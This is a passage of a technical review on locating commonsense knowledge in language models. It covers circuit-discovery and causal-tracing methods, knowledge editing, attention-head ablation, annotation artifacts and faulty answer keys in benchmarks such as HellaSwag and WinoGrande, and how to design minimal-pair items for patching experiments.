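The usual method had suggested a much wider spread. With EAP-IG, the gradient method that did best in Mueller and colleagues' comparison, a circuit for an MMLU astronomy question needed about 100,000 connections, a quarter of the model's total, to beat a random selection. Wu and Barez noticed that when the method failed on a question, it sometimes succeeded on a paraphrase, and that the circuit for the paraphrase also worked for the original. So they tried several candidate circuits and kept the best. This produced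 much smaller circuits, and they therefore attribute the earlier result to the search method rather than the model.

This is good evidence that a question that seems to need much of the network may need only a little of it. It's weaker evidence about knowledge, because MMLU answers are letters and some of the 5,000 connections must handle them. Choosing the best of many candidates also favours circuits that happen to give the right output on one question. To find out whether each question has its own components, researchers would have to measure how much the circuits for different questions overlap, preferably after removing the connections that handle the format.

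Working with single questions also causes trouble for the standard faithfulness score, which divides by the gap between the model's score on the original prompt and its score on the altered one. Averaged over many indirect object sentences, that gap is large. On one MMLU marketing question, the model preferred the right answer by 0.17 on the original prompt and by 0.39 on the altered one, so the gap was negative. A circuit that scored only 0.09 then received a faithfulness of 1.32, as if it had outdone the full model. Wu and Barez replaced the score with

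NDF = 1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |full model − altered prompt|, 1)

where each term is the preference for the right answer, with the altered prompt run through the full model. It equals 1 when the circuit matches the model and can't leave the range from 0 to 1. The 60% figure uses this measure.

Wu and Barez's comparison on indirect object sentences shows why researchers average scores across a dataset. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, a circuit built from one sentence recovered less than half of the model's performance on that sentence, while a circuit built from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez explain that gradients are noisy, so an irrelevant connection can get a high score on one sentence, and averaging dilutes such scores. This works because every sentence requires the same procedure. On a commonsense benchmark,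 a connection with a high score on only a few questions may be noise, or it may carry the fact that those questions depend on, and averaging discards it in either case.

The layers that matter most for recalling a fact seem to vary from fact to fact. Earlier work had averaged over many facts and placed them in the early-to-middle MLP layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts, such as that Paris is in France, one at a time in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For many facts, the layer with the strongest effect fell outside layers 4 to 9, sometimes in layers 1 to 3 and sometimes in layers 16 to 20. These were simple facts with one-word answers, so the layers could easily vary more for commonsense questions.

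There is also some evidence that models handle everyday questions case by case. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) examines prompts about everyday situations, such as one where a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around. Accuracy varied widely between prompts that seem to test the same knowledge, and it varied in similar ways for people and many language models. The study then separately removes attention heads that respond to an abstract relation, heads that respond to a prompt's particular content, and random heads for comparison. It concludes that the content-sensitive heads drive the human-like pattern of answers.

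If models answer by recognising particular content, different questions could well depend on different information. They could still depend on the same head, because one head can carry information about paintings in one prompt and about keys in another. A map of heads would then look localized even though the knowledge was in whatever earlier components supply the head.

### Components that compensate for one another

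When an experimenter removes a component, later ones often change their behaviour and partly compensate for its absence. This is called self-repair, and researchers first saw it in the backup heads of the indirect object identification circuit.

*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one of GPT-2 small's attention heads, measured which components compensate when the three name mover heads are removed. It compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal. A head's share of the repair is the change in its contribution divided by the total change across all later components. Two heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Both normally work against the answer by lowering the logits of names that earlier heads have promoted. Without the name movers, they have less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's logit by less. Much of the apparent backup is therefore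 reduced suppression, which doesn't require a spare component to take over the name movers' job.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families and sizes, and on ordinary text instead of templates. One cause is the normalization step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, and the step then scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Another cause is small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and stop when the head is removed.

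Later components compensated imperfectly for the removed head, and how much they compensated varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Sometimes they overcorrected, and the model did better without a head that had been helping it. On a benchmark, a component could therefore be equally important to two questions but appear important to only one. Averaging across questions would then mix real differences in how the model answers with differences in how well it compensates for the missing component.

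### Tracing judgments of plausibility

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) looks for commonsense knowledge directly, using short statements instead of benchmark questions. It uses two datasets, PEP3k and 20Q, of subject-verb-object statements that are either plausible ("Soil absorbs oil") or implausible ("Tree kick ball"). The model answers "True" or "False", so the experimenter can compare two competing words at one position.

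Gupta and colleagues studied GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, both from 2019. Without further training, GPT-2 XL correctly judged 51.3% of the PEP3k statements and 51.9% of those from 20Q, near the 50% expected from guessing. To trace its answers, they added noise to the subject, verb or object and then restored one hidden state at a time, but the effects showed no clear pattern. After they fine-tuned the model on the task, its accuracy rose to 77.1% on PEP3k and 74.0% on 20Q, and tracing showed strong effects in early MLP layers at the last token of the noised word. Earlier studies of encyclopedic facts had found the strongest effects in the middle layers.

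A model that guesses has no correct behaviour to locate, so a flat map from such a model can't show whether it stores knowledge in a few places or many. The fine-tuned model's clear map is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning taught the model to give these verdicts. The early layers may contain what GPT-2 XL had learned about soil and trees from ordinary text, or a new skill of classifying three-word statements.

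Gupta and colleagues then tried to correct the model's mistakes by editing the weights of the MLP layers. They adapted MEMIT, which inserts many new associations into a few neighbouring layers at once. The original method edits only the subject, but they also tried the verb and the object, and searched over several groups of layers. They chose the settings on one set of statements and applied them to the model's mistakes on another. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL on PEP3k. The F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, was 76.5% before editing.

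| Edited word | Layer with the strongest tracing effect | Layers in the best edit | F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5 | 1 to 5 | 84.7% |
| Verb | 5 | 6 to 8 | 91.9% |
| Object | 12 | 3 to 5 | 86.7% |

Fine-tuning the model again on its mistakes reached 80.9%, 11 points below the verb edit. On 20Q, the best edit changed the object in layers 1 to 3 and raised F1 from 75.8% to 88.1%, about 11 points better than fine-tuning. These scores count mistakes for which the editor supplied the right verdict, so they measure how many corrections worked, not how well the model judges new statements.

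The researchers also checked what else each edit changed. For statements that both GPT-2 models got wrong, they wrote paraphrases, neighbouring statements whose verdicts shouldn't change, and pairs of supporting facts. For the false statement "Furnishings make noise", the supporting facts are that furnishings are inanimate objects and that inanimate objects can't make noise. On PEP3k, the verb edit corrected 88% of the original statements, but accuracy on paraphrases rose only from 34% to 37%, and accuracy on the supporting facts stayed at 31%. Over 40% of the verdicts on neighbouring statements changed.

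Subject edits did better on paraphrases (48%) but not much better on supporting facts (36%). Gupta and colleagues call the results balanced compared with fine-tuning, which is fair, since the more thorough fine-tuning changed about three quarters of the neighbouring verdicts. But if the edited layers held the knowledge behind a verdict, correcting them should have affected the model's outputs about inanimate objects. The edits seem to have changed the link from a particular statement to "True" or "False".

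### Tracing free-text answers

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) reaches a different conclusion about where such knowledge is. It finds that the MLP layers that matter most are mainly the early and middle ones, while the attention layers that matter are scattered through most of the model. The paper turns 15,600 entries from ATOMIC, a database of everyday causes and effects, into prompts with written answers. For example, one prompt says that PersonX is about to get married and asks what PersonX wants as a result, and the target answer is "live happily ever after". The tracing covers 2,300 samples, 100 for each of 23 kinds of relation.

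Target answers in the dataset average 16 tokens, so the study doesn't use the probability of an answer. The experimenters damaged the prompt with noise, restored one layer, let the model write a reply, and had GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 8B rate how similar it was to the target. They used the average rating as the layer's contribution. Unlike probabilities, these ratings can be low even when the model has recovered the relevant knowledge. For example, someone about to get married may want to book a hall or invite relatives, but a model that gave either answer could receive a low rating if the target was something else. A rating also depends on the whole reply, so it may not reflect a small increase in the target's probability.

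The models may also have had little correct behaviour to restore. Before any editing, GPT-J scored 14.5 and LLaMA-2 7B scored 18.7 on the study's main measure of agreement with the target answers. The maps for Gupta and colleagues' untrained model were chaotic because it had little correct behaviour to restore.

The scatter over attention layers could also come from the way the study selected layers. For each sample, it counted the three highest-rated layers as the place where the knowledge was stored. Every sample has a top three, even if restoring attention layers has no effect and the ratings differ only by chance. In a model with 28 layers, such as GPT-J, picking three layers at random would mark each layer for about 11 of the 100 samples in every relation, which would look like knowledge scattered over most layers. A fair comparison would need the effect sizes or a repeat of the experiment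 with shuffled targets.

As a check, the study measures how much each layer changes the model's internal state by comparing the state before and after the layer. It assumes that low similarity means a large contribution, but contradicts this in its results by interpreting a similarity near zero as a sign that the layer is not very helpful. Even with a consistent interpretation, a layer that changes the state a lot may be doing something unrelated to the answer.

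In the study's own experiments, editing the MLP layers helped far more than editing the attention layers. Its method, which selects layers separately for each prompt and edits both MLP and attention weights, brought GPT-J to 60.3 on the same measure. The score was 58.5 without the attention edits and 18.8 without the MLP edits, the latter only four points above the unedited model. This gap would be some evidence that attention layers don't store a large share of this knowledge if edits worked best where the model stores it, but Hase and colleagues found that they don't.

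### Editing knowledge without finding it

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing on the same 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP layers around a given depth. They then used ROME to make the model state something false, such as that Paris is in a different country. ROME is an editing method from the research that had placed facts in the early-to-middle layers. They repeated the edit at nine depths and measured how much it raised the probability of the false answer.

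Edit success had little relation to the strength of the tracing effect at most layers, although the two should rise together if edits work best where a fact is stored. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the method's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

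This result partly reflects how easy the edits were. On the researchers' scale, ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time at every depth they tried except the last layer, so there was hardly any variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But this strengthens the practical objection, because if an edit works almost anywhere, a successful edit in the early layers is no evidence that the model stores the fact there. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can presumably outweigh what the others add.

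The objection bears on Gupta and colleagues' main argument, which uses successful edits to support the tracing maps. Their own table is consistent with the objection, since the strongest tracing effect for objects was at layer 12 but the best edit changed layers 3 to 5. They cite the earlier result as one reason for searching over many layers instead of relying on the tracing peak.

They also traced the model again after editing. When they added noise to the verb, the strongest effect at the verb's last token was 0.468 in the model with edited verbs and 0.200 in a model corrected by fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that tracing and editing are connected. The result shows that tracing can detect a strong association that editing has just written into particular layers, but not that those layers held the knowledge beforehand.

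A more direct reply is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing identifies which states carry information about the answer when the model runs normally, and editing tests where new information can override it. Hase and colleagues accept this and call tracing a reasonable localization method that has given insight into how models store facts. They also designed an editing task closer to tracing, which starts from a prompt with noise on the subject and changes the weights until the model gives the true answer. Tracing effects predicted success on this task to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

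So this result removes one of the main ways of confirming the tracing maps, though it doesn't refute them. It also leaves open what a map of states shows about storage. Restoring the state at "soil" brings back everything earlier layers wrote there, and an early MLP layer may have supplied the relevant fact or only helped identify the word.

### Removing attention heads

Other studies skip tracing and remove parts of a model to see which benchmark scores fall. In an early example, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from 2022, on 14 tasks, including the commonsense benchmarks HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and WSC. They ranked the model's 4,608 attention heads by a gradient estimate of importance and removed them in steps of 10%, starting with the least important.

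Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the attention heads were removed. Without solved examples in the prompt, removing about 20% of the MLP layers also had little effect, as did removing 30% on PIQA and WinoGrande. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP layers together lowered average accuracy by 5 points.

Thirty percent of the heads is still nearly 1,400, far too many for a circuit. The important heads also overlapped considerably across tasks, and some of them were induction heads. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a common set of heads supports tasks of this kind in general. Their importance score has no counterfactual input, so any head that helps the model produce the answer text scores higher, including heads that handle grammar. Bansal and colleagues also suggest that the model may not have been trained enough to use all its parts, so newer models may have fewer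 unused parts.

Removing 70% of the heads raised the model's accuracy on WSC without solved examples, and removing a single MLP layer could raise or lower it by as much as 20 points. The version of WSC tested asks whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, so a component that affects the model's overall leaning towards yes or no could change many answers at once. A drop in accuracy caused by a shift in that leaning would look like lost knowledge about the schemas.

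Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for much smaller sets of heads in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Removing heads one at a time takes over a thousand evaluations for an 8-billion-parameter model, so they switched off random groups instead:

1. Switch off a random 1% to 5% of the heads and measure performance on a small sample of the task, usually 100 questions.
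2. Repeat this 100 or 200 times, with each head switched off about equally often.
3. Fit a regression that predicts performance from which heads were off, with a penalty that sets most heads' effects to zero.
4. Remove the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects and test the model on full benchmarks.

The regression is y = Φx + ε, where y is the vector of measured scores, Φ records which heads were turned off in each run, x is the vector of each head's unknown effect, and ε is whatever the summed effects don't explain. It can work with few runs only if few heads matter and their effects are roughly additive.

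| Task used for the search | Drop on that task after removing five heads | Drop on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 23 to 61 points | 0.2 to 1.3 points |
| Programming (MBPP) | 7 to 49 points | 0.7 to 3.7 points |
| Swearing | 22 to 80 points | 0.1 to 1.5 points |
| Rhyming | 17 to 33 points | 0.5 to 3.6 points |

The search for task-specific heads did not include commonsense tasks. HellaSwag was used only as one of four general benchmarks, along with BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU, to show that the damage is specific. Scores on these benchmarks dropped only slightly, so the benchmarks don't depend on the heads for mathematics or rhyming, but this result doesn't show whether HellaSwag depends on five heads of its own.

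Mathematics is also better suited to localization than commonsense reasoning is. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing two heads caused most of the drop in performance on GSM8K. Earlier work had found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. Every arithmetic expression contains numbers, so the same two heads can help across questions. Keeping the important heads but removing most of the others left the model performing poorly, so even in mathematics the important heads are necessary but far from sufficient.

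They also found that most of the models have a few "universal" heads in the earliest layers that nearly everything depends on. Removing one of them from Llama-3.1 8B lowered its scores by 38 points on the general benchmarks and 81 on mathematics, and the model gave every option in multiple-choice questions an extremely low likelihood. A search on HellaSwag might therefore rank such a head first, even if it had nothing to do with everyday events.

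The smaller Llama models also have heads that affect MMLU and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing one such head reduced scores on both to about the 25% expected from guessing, but left scores on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC Challenge largely unchanged. Bair and colleagues suspect that these heads handle the question format rather than the knowledge. That seems likely, because the standard evaluation software scores the answer letter on MMLU and WMDP but the full text of each ending on HellaSwag. In Llama-3.1 8B they found no such head, and only weak localization for WMDP.

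Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, also treat commonsense as a side test. They used mathematics and programming problems to locate neurons that help models reach correct answers through long written reasoning. When they amplified the neurons found with programming problems, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, rose from 21.1% to 22.7%. Guessing would yield 20%. They cite the increase as evidence of reasoning ability that transfers across domains, but accuracy so close to chance reveals little about how the model answers commonsense questions.

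The toy model suggests that Bair and colleagues' method would struggle on a benchmark where each question depends on five different components. Switching off 2% of 1,000 components would disturb about a tenth of the questions, whichever components they were. Every run would therefore give nearly the same score, leaving too little variation for the regression to estimate each component's effect. Backups would be just as hard to detect, because both members of a given pair would be off in only about one run in 2,500. A search for commonsense heads would probably have to group the questions by the knowledge they require before averaging over them.

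## Annotation artifacts and faulty questions

Grouping commonsense questions by the knowledge they require only helps if models use that knowledge to answer them. Models can often answer without it, because the way people built the dataset left patterns, called annotation artifacts, that reveal the answer. Some questions also have a wrong answer key or several good answers. Both problems change what a patching experiment measures.

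### How artifacts get into the benchmarks

In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model that can tell the two kinds of text apart can pick the right ending without the context. Zellers and colleagues had already found this problem in SWAG, an earlier dataset of video captions with machine-written wrong endings. BERT, a model from 2018, scored 86.7% on SWAG after fine-tuning, where guessing would score 25%. It still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending.

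They built HellaSwag with a better generator and a stronger version of a procedure called adversarial filtering:

1. A language model writes many candidate wrong endings for each context.
2. The researchers split the questions at random and train a classifier on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other part, they replace generated endings that the classifier easily detects with ones that it finds harder.
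4. They repeat this with a new split and a new classifier until the classifier's accuracy levels off.

The generator limits how well adversarial filtering works. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% with the generator used for SWAG, but it dropped below 30% with video caption endings from OpenAI's first GPT model.

The procedure also removes only the cues that its classifier, BERT, can detect, and newer models may detect others. The human check that followed probably added some cues back. Crowd workers saw the true ending next to five filtered ones, and Zellers and colleagues replaced any generated ending that a worker rated as realistic. This raised human accuracy on the video captions from 60% to 94%, but it favoured wrong endings that look odd even by themselves. BERT's accuracy also rose during this step.

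PIQA avoids the contrast between human and machine writing because crowd workers wrote both solutions. Bisk and colleagues found that right and wrong solutions have nearly the same distribution of lengths and share at least 85% of their vocabulary. But workers sometimes made a solution wrong by adding a negation or changing a number, and some wrote a solution, like the one with the tin can, that would fail for almost any goal. A reader can reject such a solution without knowing the goal. In another item, the goal is to find something lost on a carpet, and the wrong solution puts a solid seal over the end of the vacuum cleaner.

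The usual artifact in Winograd schemas is word association. Sakaguchi and colleagues criticise a pair of sentences in which lions ate zebras because "they" are either predators or meaty. "Predators" is associated with lions and "meaty" with zebras, regardless of the rest of the sentence. WSC's expert authors tried to avoid such pairs, but *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) identified 37 of its 273 sentences (13.5%) as associative.

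WinoGrande's artifacts can be harder to notice. In one pair of questions, a monkey enjoys some balls and ignores some blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. Matching the positive word to the toy he liked and the negative word to the one he didn't gives the right answers, and the same pattern answers other questions. To find such questions, Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AFLite, which Bisk and colleagues also used for PIQA. In each round, it trains 64 linear classifiers on random samples of 10,000 questions, using a language model's internal representation of each question. It then discards up to 500 questions that at least 75% of the classifiers answered correctly without having trained on them.

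This filtering removes questions that one simple rule can answer, which makes WinoGrande a better test but less suitable for a circuit study. The remaining questions could still share more complex procedures.

### Answering without the context

A choices-only baseline measures how often a model picks the right option without seeing the question or context. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test on four models from 2023, using HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC Challenge. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, choosing the right HellaSwag ending 58.5% of the time.

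This doesn't mean that the endings give away 58.5% of the answers, since a model that guesses on the remaining questions will get a quarter of those right as well. If the endings settle a share a of the questions and the model guesses on the rest, then

a + 0.25 × (1 − a) = 0.585, so a ≈ 0.45

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, repeated the test with newer models and all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. They mostly scored the full text of each ending by its average log-probability per token. When they removed the context, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same on average, whether right or wrong. Replacing the context with "Lorem ipsum" filler gave similar results.

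Patching experiments usually keep only the questions that a model answers correctly, so the more relevant figure is how many of those it still gets right without the context. It can be calculated from the results of Chizhov and colleagues:

| Model | Scoring | Right with context | Right both with and without | Share of right answers that don't need the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Full endings | 62% | 43% | 69% |
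| Qwen 2.5 32B | Full endings | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Full endings | 87% | 64% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Option number | 92% | 67% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Option number | 86% | 45% | 52% |

Some of these will be lucky guesses, but the shares are still large. Keeping only correct answers makes the problem worse, since Qwen answers 60% of the dataset from the endings alone, and those questions make up 71% of the ones it gets right. OLMo's accuracy is about the same with both scoring formats, but it relies on the context much more when it sees all the endings and outputs a number.

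Chizhov and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the endings for errors. It judged at least one wrong ending to be nonsense in 84.5% of the questions and ungrammatical in 39.4%. It judged the right ending to be nonsense in 1.5% and ungrammatical in 6.1%, although each question has three wrong endings and only one right one. Length could be another cue. Llama 3.2 1B answered 72% of questions correctly when the longest ending was right and 59% when it was wrong.

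They argue that a benchmark that models can answer without the context doesn't accurately measure commonsense reasoning. This is a fair objection to HellaSwag's total score, but rejecting an ending without the context can still take everyday knowledge. In an item that Zellers and colleagues print, one wrong ending implies that drivers should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. The sentence is grammatical, and a reader needs to know something about traffic to reject it. PIQA's tin can item is similar. A model may use common sense on these items, but an experimenter who patches the context or the goal won't find where in the model this happens.

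Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for the choices-only scores. To test for memorization, they gave models the question with four identical copies of the right answer, four blank options, or no options, so that only a model that had memorized the answer letter could do well. Accuracy was above the baseline in only one case, and barely, so exact memorization is an unlikely explanation.

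When LLaMA-2 70B judged each HellaSwag ending separately as true or false, it did worse than when it saw all four together, which suggests that it compares them. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better when they judged the endings separately.

Finally, Balepur and colleagues had the models invent the missing question from the options and then answer it. On HellaSwag, three of the four models did better with this method than with the options alone. The researchers then examined 43 ARC questions for which LLaMA-2 had invented an answerable question and chosen the right answer. In 42% of these, the invented question had the same meaning as the original. They therefore warn against treating every choices-only success as a shortcut. The result also means that the endings can carry some of the same information as the context, so patching that replaces the context may not remove that information from the model.

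### Scoring Winograd twins together

Winograd schemas offer some protection against artifacts because a model has to change its answer between the twins. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) credited a model only if it answered both twins correctly, a criterion Yamakoshi and colleagues later used. Elazar's team fine-tuned RoBERTa large, a 2019 model, on WinoGrande and tested it on full sentences and on two kinds of damaged sentence. One had both candidate nouns removed, and the other kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the two nouns. The table gives the share of pairs with both answers right, where chance is 25%.

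| What the sentence contains | WSC | WSC without associative sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 79.4% | 79.1% | 58.5% |
| Candidate nouns removed | 40.4% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 33.9% | 25.0% | 22.3% |

WSC has more artifacts than WinoGrande, even though experts wrote it. The ALBERT experiment left open whether the final clause alone was enough to solve some pairs. Most of the experiment's pairs came from WinoGrande, where RoBERTa did no better than chance when given only that clause (last row). This evidence is indirect because Elazar and colleagues tested a different model, but it makes simple association a less likely explanation of the ALBERT results.

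A model could also learn everyday facts from the WinoGrande training questions. To find out what models knew beforehand, Elazar and colleagues tested six versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the deciding word, so the models had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "because the trophy is too ___".

Only the WinoGrande results fit Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that the models perform at random. On WinoGrande, the models got between 7.6% and 20.8% of the pairs right, all below chance. On WSC, the largest ALBERT got 57.6% and RoBERTa large 47.8%, and both stayed well above chance after the researchers removed the associative sentences. The researchers trust the WinoGrande results more because WSC has more artifacts, but they acknowledge that some less natural sentences in WinoGrande may have affected the models.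 All of these models date from 2018 or 2019, and *WinoWhat* lists much higher accuracy for newer models on single WinoGrande sentences.

The smallest ALBERT was right on 52.8% of single WinoGrande sentences, slightly above chance, but on only 7.6% of pairs, which is below chance. It therefore gave the same answer to both twins in about 90% of pairs. In the trophy example, it would choose "large" for both the trophy and the suitcase. Such twins are unsuitable for patching.

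### Wrong and disputed answers

Faulty answer keys are a separate problem. Chizhov and colleagues had Claude check HellaSwag's official answers. It rejected 3.7% of them, found no plausible ending in 4.1% of the questions, and judged another ending just as good in 21.1%. That last rate was 31.3% for questions based on video captions and 16.3% for those based on WikiHow. These rates come from one model, and another annotator could give very different ones. Claude was also given the official answer, which may have made it more likely to accept it.

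On the questions where Claude found no plausible ending, Qwen 2.5 32B still chose the official answer 83% of the time when shown all four endings. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that it picks the least bad option. A patching experiment would count these choices as correct and include them in the average.

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) collected human judgments on 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, a benchmark about everyday social situations. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) without seeing the other options. In 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating wasn't the official answer. For example, in a question about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves, "proud"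 had an average rating of 4.8, higher than the official answer's.

When people saw all the options together, their majority vote matched the official answer in over 87% of cases. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from judging options separately, as a model does when an evaluator scores each ending as text. But the disputed questions were harder in the usual format too. On Social IQa, people chose the official answer 71% of the time on disputed questions and 94% on the rest, while nine language models averaged 54% and 84%. Palta and colleagues found that many of the disputed questions were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question.

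They didn't test PIQA, but Bisk and colleagues, who created it, mention similar cases. A web search showed that some of the errors they inspected were correct answers. They also write that both solutions to some problems may work, but one is more convenient, as in the question about setting the clocks in a house.

Some answer keys also depend on very few people. In *SWAG* (2018), each of the last 112,000 questions was checked by only one crowd worker. If a worker ranked a generated ending above the real one, the dataset gained an extra training question with the generated ending as the right answer.

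A wrong answer key reverses the sign of the logit difference. If the model prefers the correct answer, a component that promotes it then appears harmful. If a share w of the keys is wrong and all effects are equal in size, the average measured effect is (1 − 2w) times its true value. For w = 3.7%, this reduces the average by only 7.4%.

Experimenters can avoid most of this loss by dropping questions where the model's answer differs from the answer key. In any remaining questions with wrong keys, the model chose the same wrong answer, perhaps because of an artifact or by luck. When a question has two good answers, the model may only slightly prefer one of them, which makes rescaled patching effects unstable.

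### What artifacts do to a patching experiment

Suppose someone has written a second context for each HellaSwag question, and a component that carries information from the context has an effect of E logits on the questions where the model uses it. If the model answers a share a of the questions from the endings alone, patching the context changes nothing on those, so

mean effect = a × 0 + (1 − a) × E = (1 − a)E

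With a = 0.6 and an effect of 2 logits, the mean effect is 0.8 logits. A component that only handles the answer format, with an effect of 1 logit on every question, would then rank higher. With a = 0.45, as estimated for LLaMA-2 70B, the mean is 1.1 logits and the format component ranks lower. The ranking can therefore depend on how many questions have artifacts.

This calculation assumes that the model ignores the context whenever the endings are enough to answer the question. If the model uses both, patching would still have some effect on those questions, and the mean would be higher than 0.8. A choices-only test shows whether a model can answer without the context, but not whether it ignores the context when it is there.

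Dividing a component's effect by the total change can hide the dilution. Suppose the model uses the context on only 40% of the questions. On those questions, changing the context moves the logit difference by 5, and one component accounts for 2 of that, a ratio of 0.4. Averaged over all the questions, the component's effect is 0.8 and the total change is 2, so the ratio is still 0.4. Calculating the ratio separately for each question would expose the problem, because the total change is close to zero on the other 60%.

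Patching can also change the artifact when twin sentences differ only in the words that give away the answer, such as "predators" and "meaty" in the pair about lions and zebras. Patching would then find the components that carry these words' associations to the pronoun. The effects might be large and consistent, and the model would pass joint scoring because association gives the right answer to both twins. However, the circuit would perform word association rather than work out who ate whom.

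The letter format has a similar weakness, because when an experimenter reorders HellaSwag's endings, the errors in the wrong endings move with them. Wiegreffe and colleagues' result for layer 24 would look the same whether the model chose the most fluent ending or the one that fits the context.

### Checks before patching

Researchers can detect many of these problems before they start patching. For HellaSwag and PIQA, they can first run the model without the context or goal and set aside the questions it still gets right. A single run would discard many good questions, because a model that guesses among four endings will be right a quarter of the time. Repeating the test with the options in different orders, or requiring a clear preference for the right answer, reduces this loss.

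Chizhov and colleagues applied such a filter to create GoldenSwag, a subset of 1,525 HellaSwag questions (15.2% of the validation set). They removed questions that Claude had marked as faulty, most of those whose endings differed a lot in length, and those that at least seven of their ten models answered correctly without the context. PleIAs published the subset and Claude's annotations as *GoldenSwag* (2025), so other researchers can apply stricter or looser filters.

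On GoldenSwag, the smaller models scored below chance without the context. But the filter had removed the questions that these same models got right, which would lower their scores even if some artifacts remained. Testing models that played no part in the filtering would give more convincing evidence that the artifacts are gone. A model in a circuit study may also rely on cues that most of the ten models missed, so researchers should run the choices-only test on the model they plan to patch.

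GoldenSwag's 1,525 questions are more than enough for a circuit experiment, since Zhang and Nanda used only 500 indirect object prompts. But it still has no counterfactual contexts, and most of its endings are long because they come from WikiHow. Claude found grammatical errors in 95.7% of the video caption contexts, and the filter excluded all of these, so at most about 140 questions can have the much shorter video caption endings.

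For Winograd schemas, experimenters can score both sentences in a pair together and keep only the pairs where the model answers both correctly. Pairs like the one about lions pass this check, so experimenters should also test the model on the final clause alone and set aside any pair it still answers correctly.

A synonym control like Yamakoshi and colleagues' tests whether a result depends on particular words, though it can't rule out associations that synonyms share. Experimenters can also swap the candidates. If "Paul" and "George" are swapped in the sentence about the phone call, the answer should change with them. For HellaSwag, experimenters could correct the grammar of the wrong endings. If the model then changed its answer, the errors had probably been helping it.

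The most informative check is to run patching separately on the questions that the model can answer without the context and on those that it can't. A component that matters equally in both groups probably handles the format or something else they share. One that matters only when the model needs the context is a better candidate for linking the context to the ending. The groups may differ in topic and difficulty, so researchers should match them on these as far as possible. Balepur and colleagues' results are another reason to keep both groups, since a model that infers the missing question from the options may be using the kind of reasoning that the researchers want to find.

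Finding a circuit that relies on an artifact still reveals something true about the model. If a model gets many HellaSwag questions right by rejecting ungrammatical endings, the components that do this explain much of its score, perhaps more than any component that uses the context. Vig and colleagues, for example, localized a shortcut based on gender stereotypes and described it as a shortcut. But it would be a mistake to call a grammar circuit a commonsense circuit. Researchers can test for the difference by correcting the grammar of the endings, which should remove a grammar circuit's advantage but leave a commonsense circuit useful.

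## Rebuilding commonsense questions as minimal pairs

Filters such as GoldenSwag remove faulty questions, but they can't add the second context that HellaSwag lacks. Researchers have to write one for each question or write new questions in pairs. Since 2019, several groups have built sets of minimal pairs, which are texts with one controlled difference that changes the right answer. Most of these groups wanted to detect models that rely on shortcuts and didn't design their pairs for patching, so many of the items need more work before researchers can use them in circuit experiments.

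### Two contexts and two targets

The ideal item has two contexts, C1 and C2, and two targets, T1 and T2. T1 is right only after C1, and T2 is right only after C2. If s(T|C) is the model's score for target T after context C, such as a logit, the interaction score combines all four scores:

I = [s(T1|C1) − s(T2|C1)] − [s(T1|C2) − s(T2|C2)]

The first bracket measures how much the model prefers T1 where T1 is right, and the second measures how much it prefers T1 where T1 is wrong. To see what the subtraction removes, split each score into three parts:

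s(T|C) = a(T) + b(C) + f(T, C)

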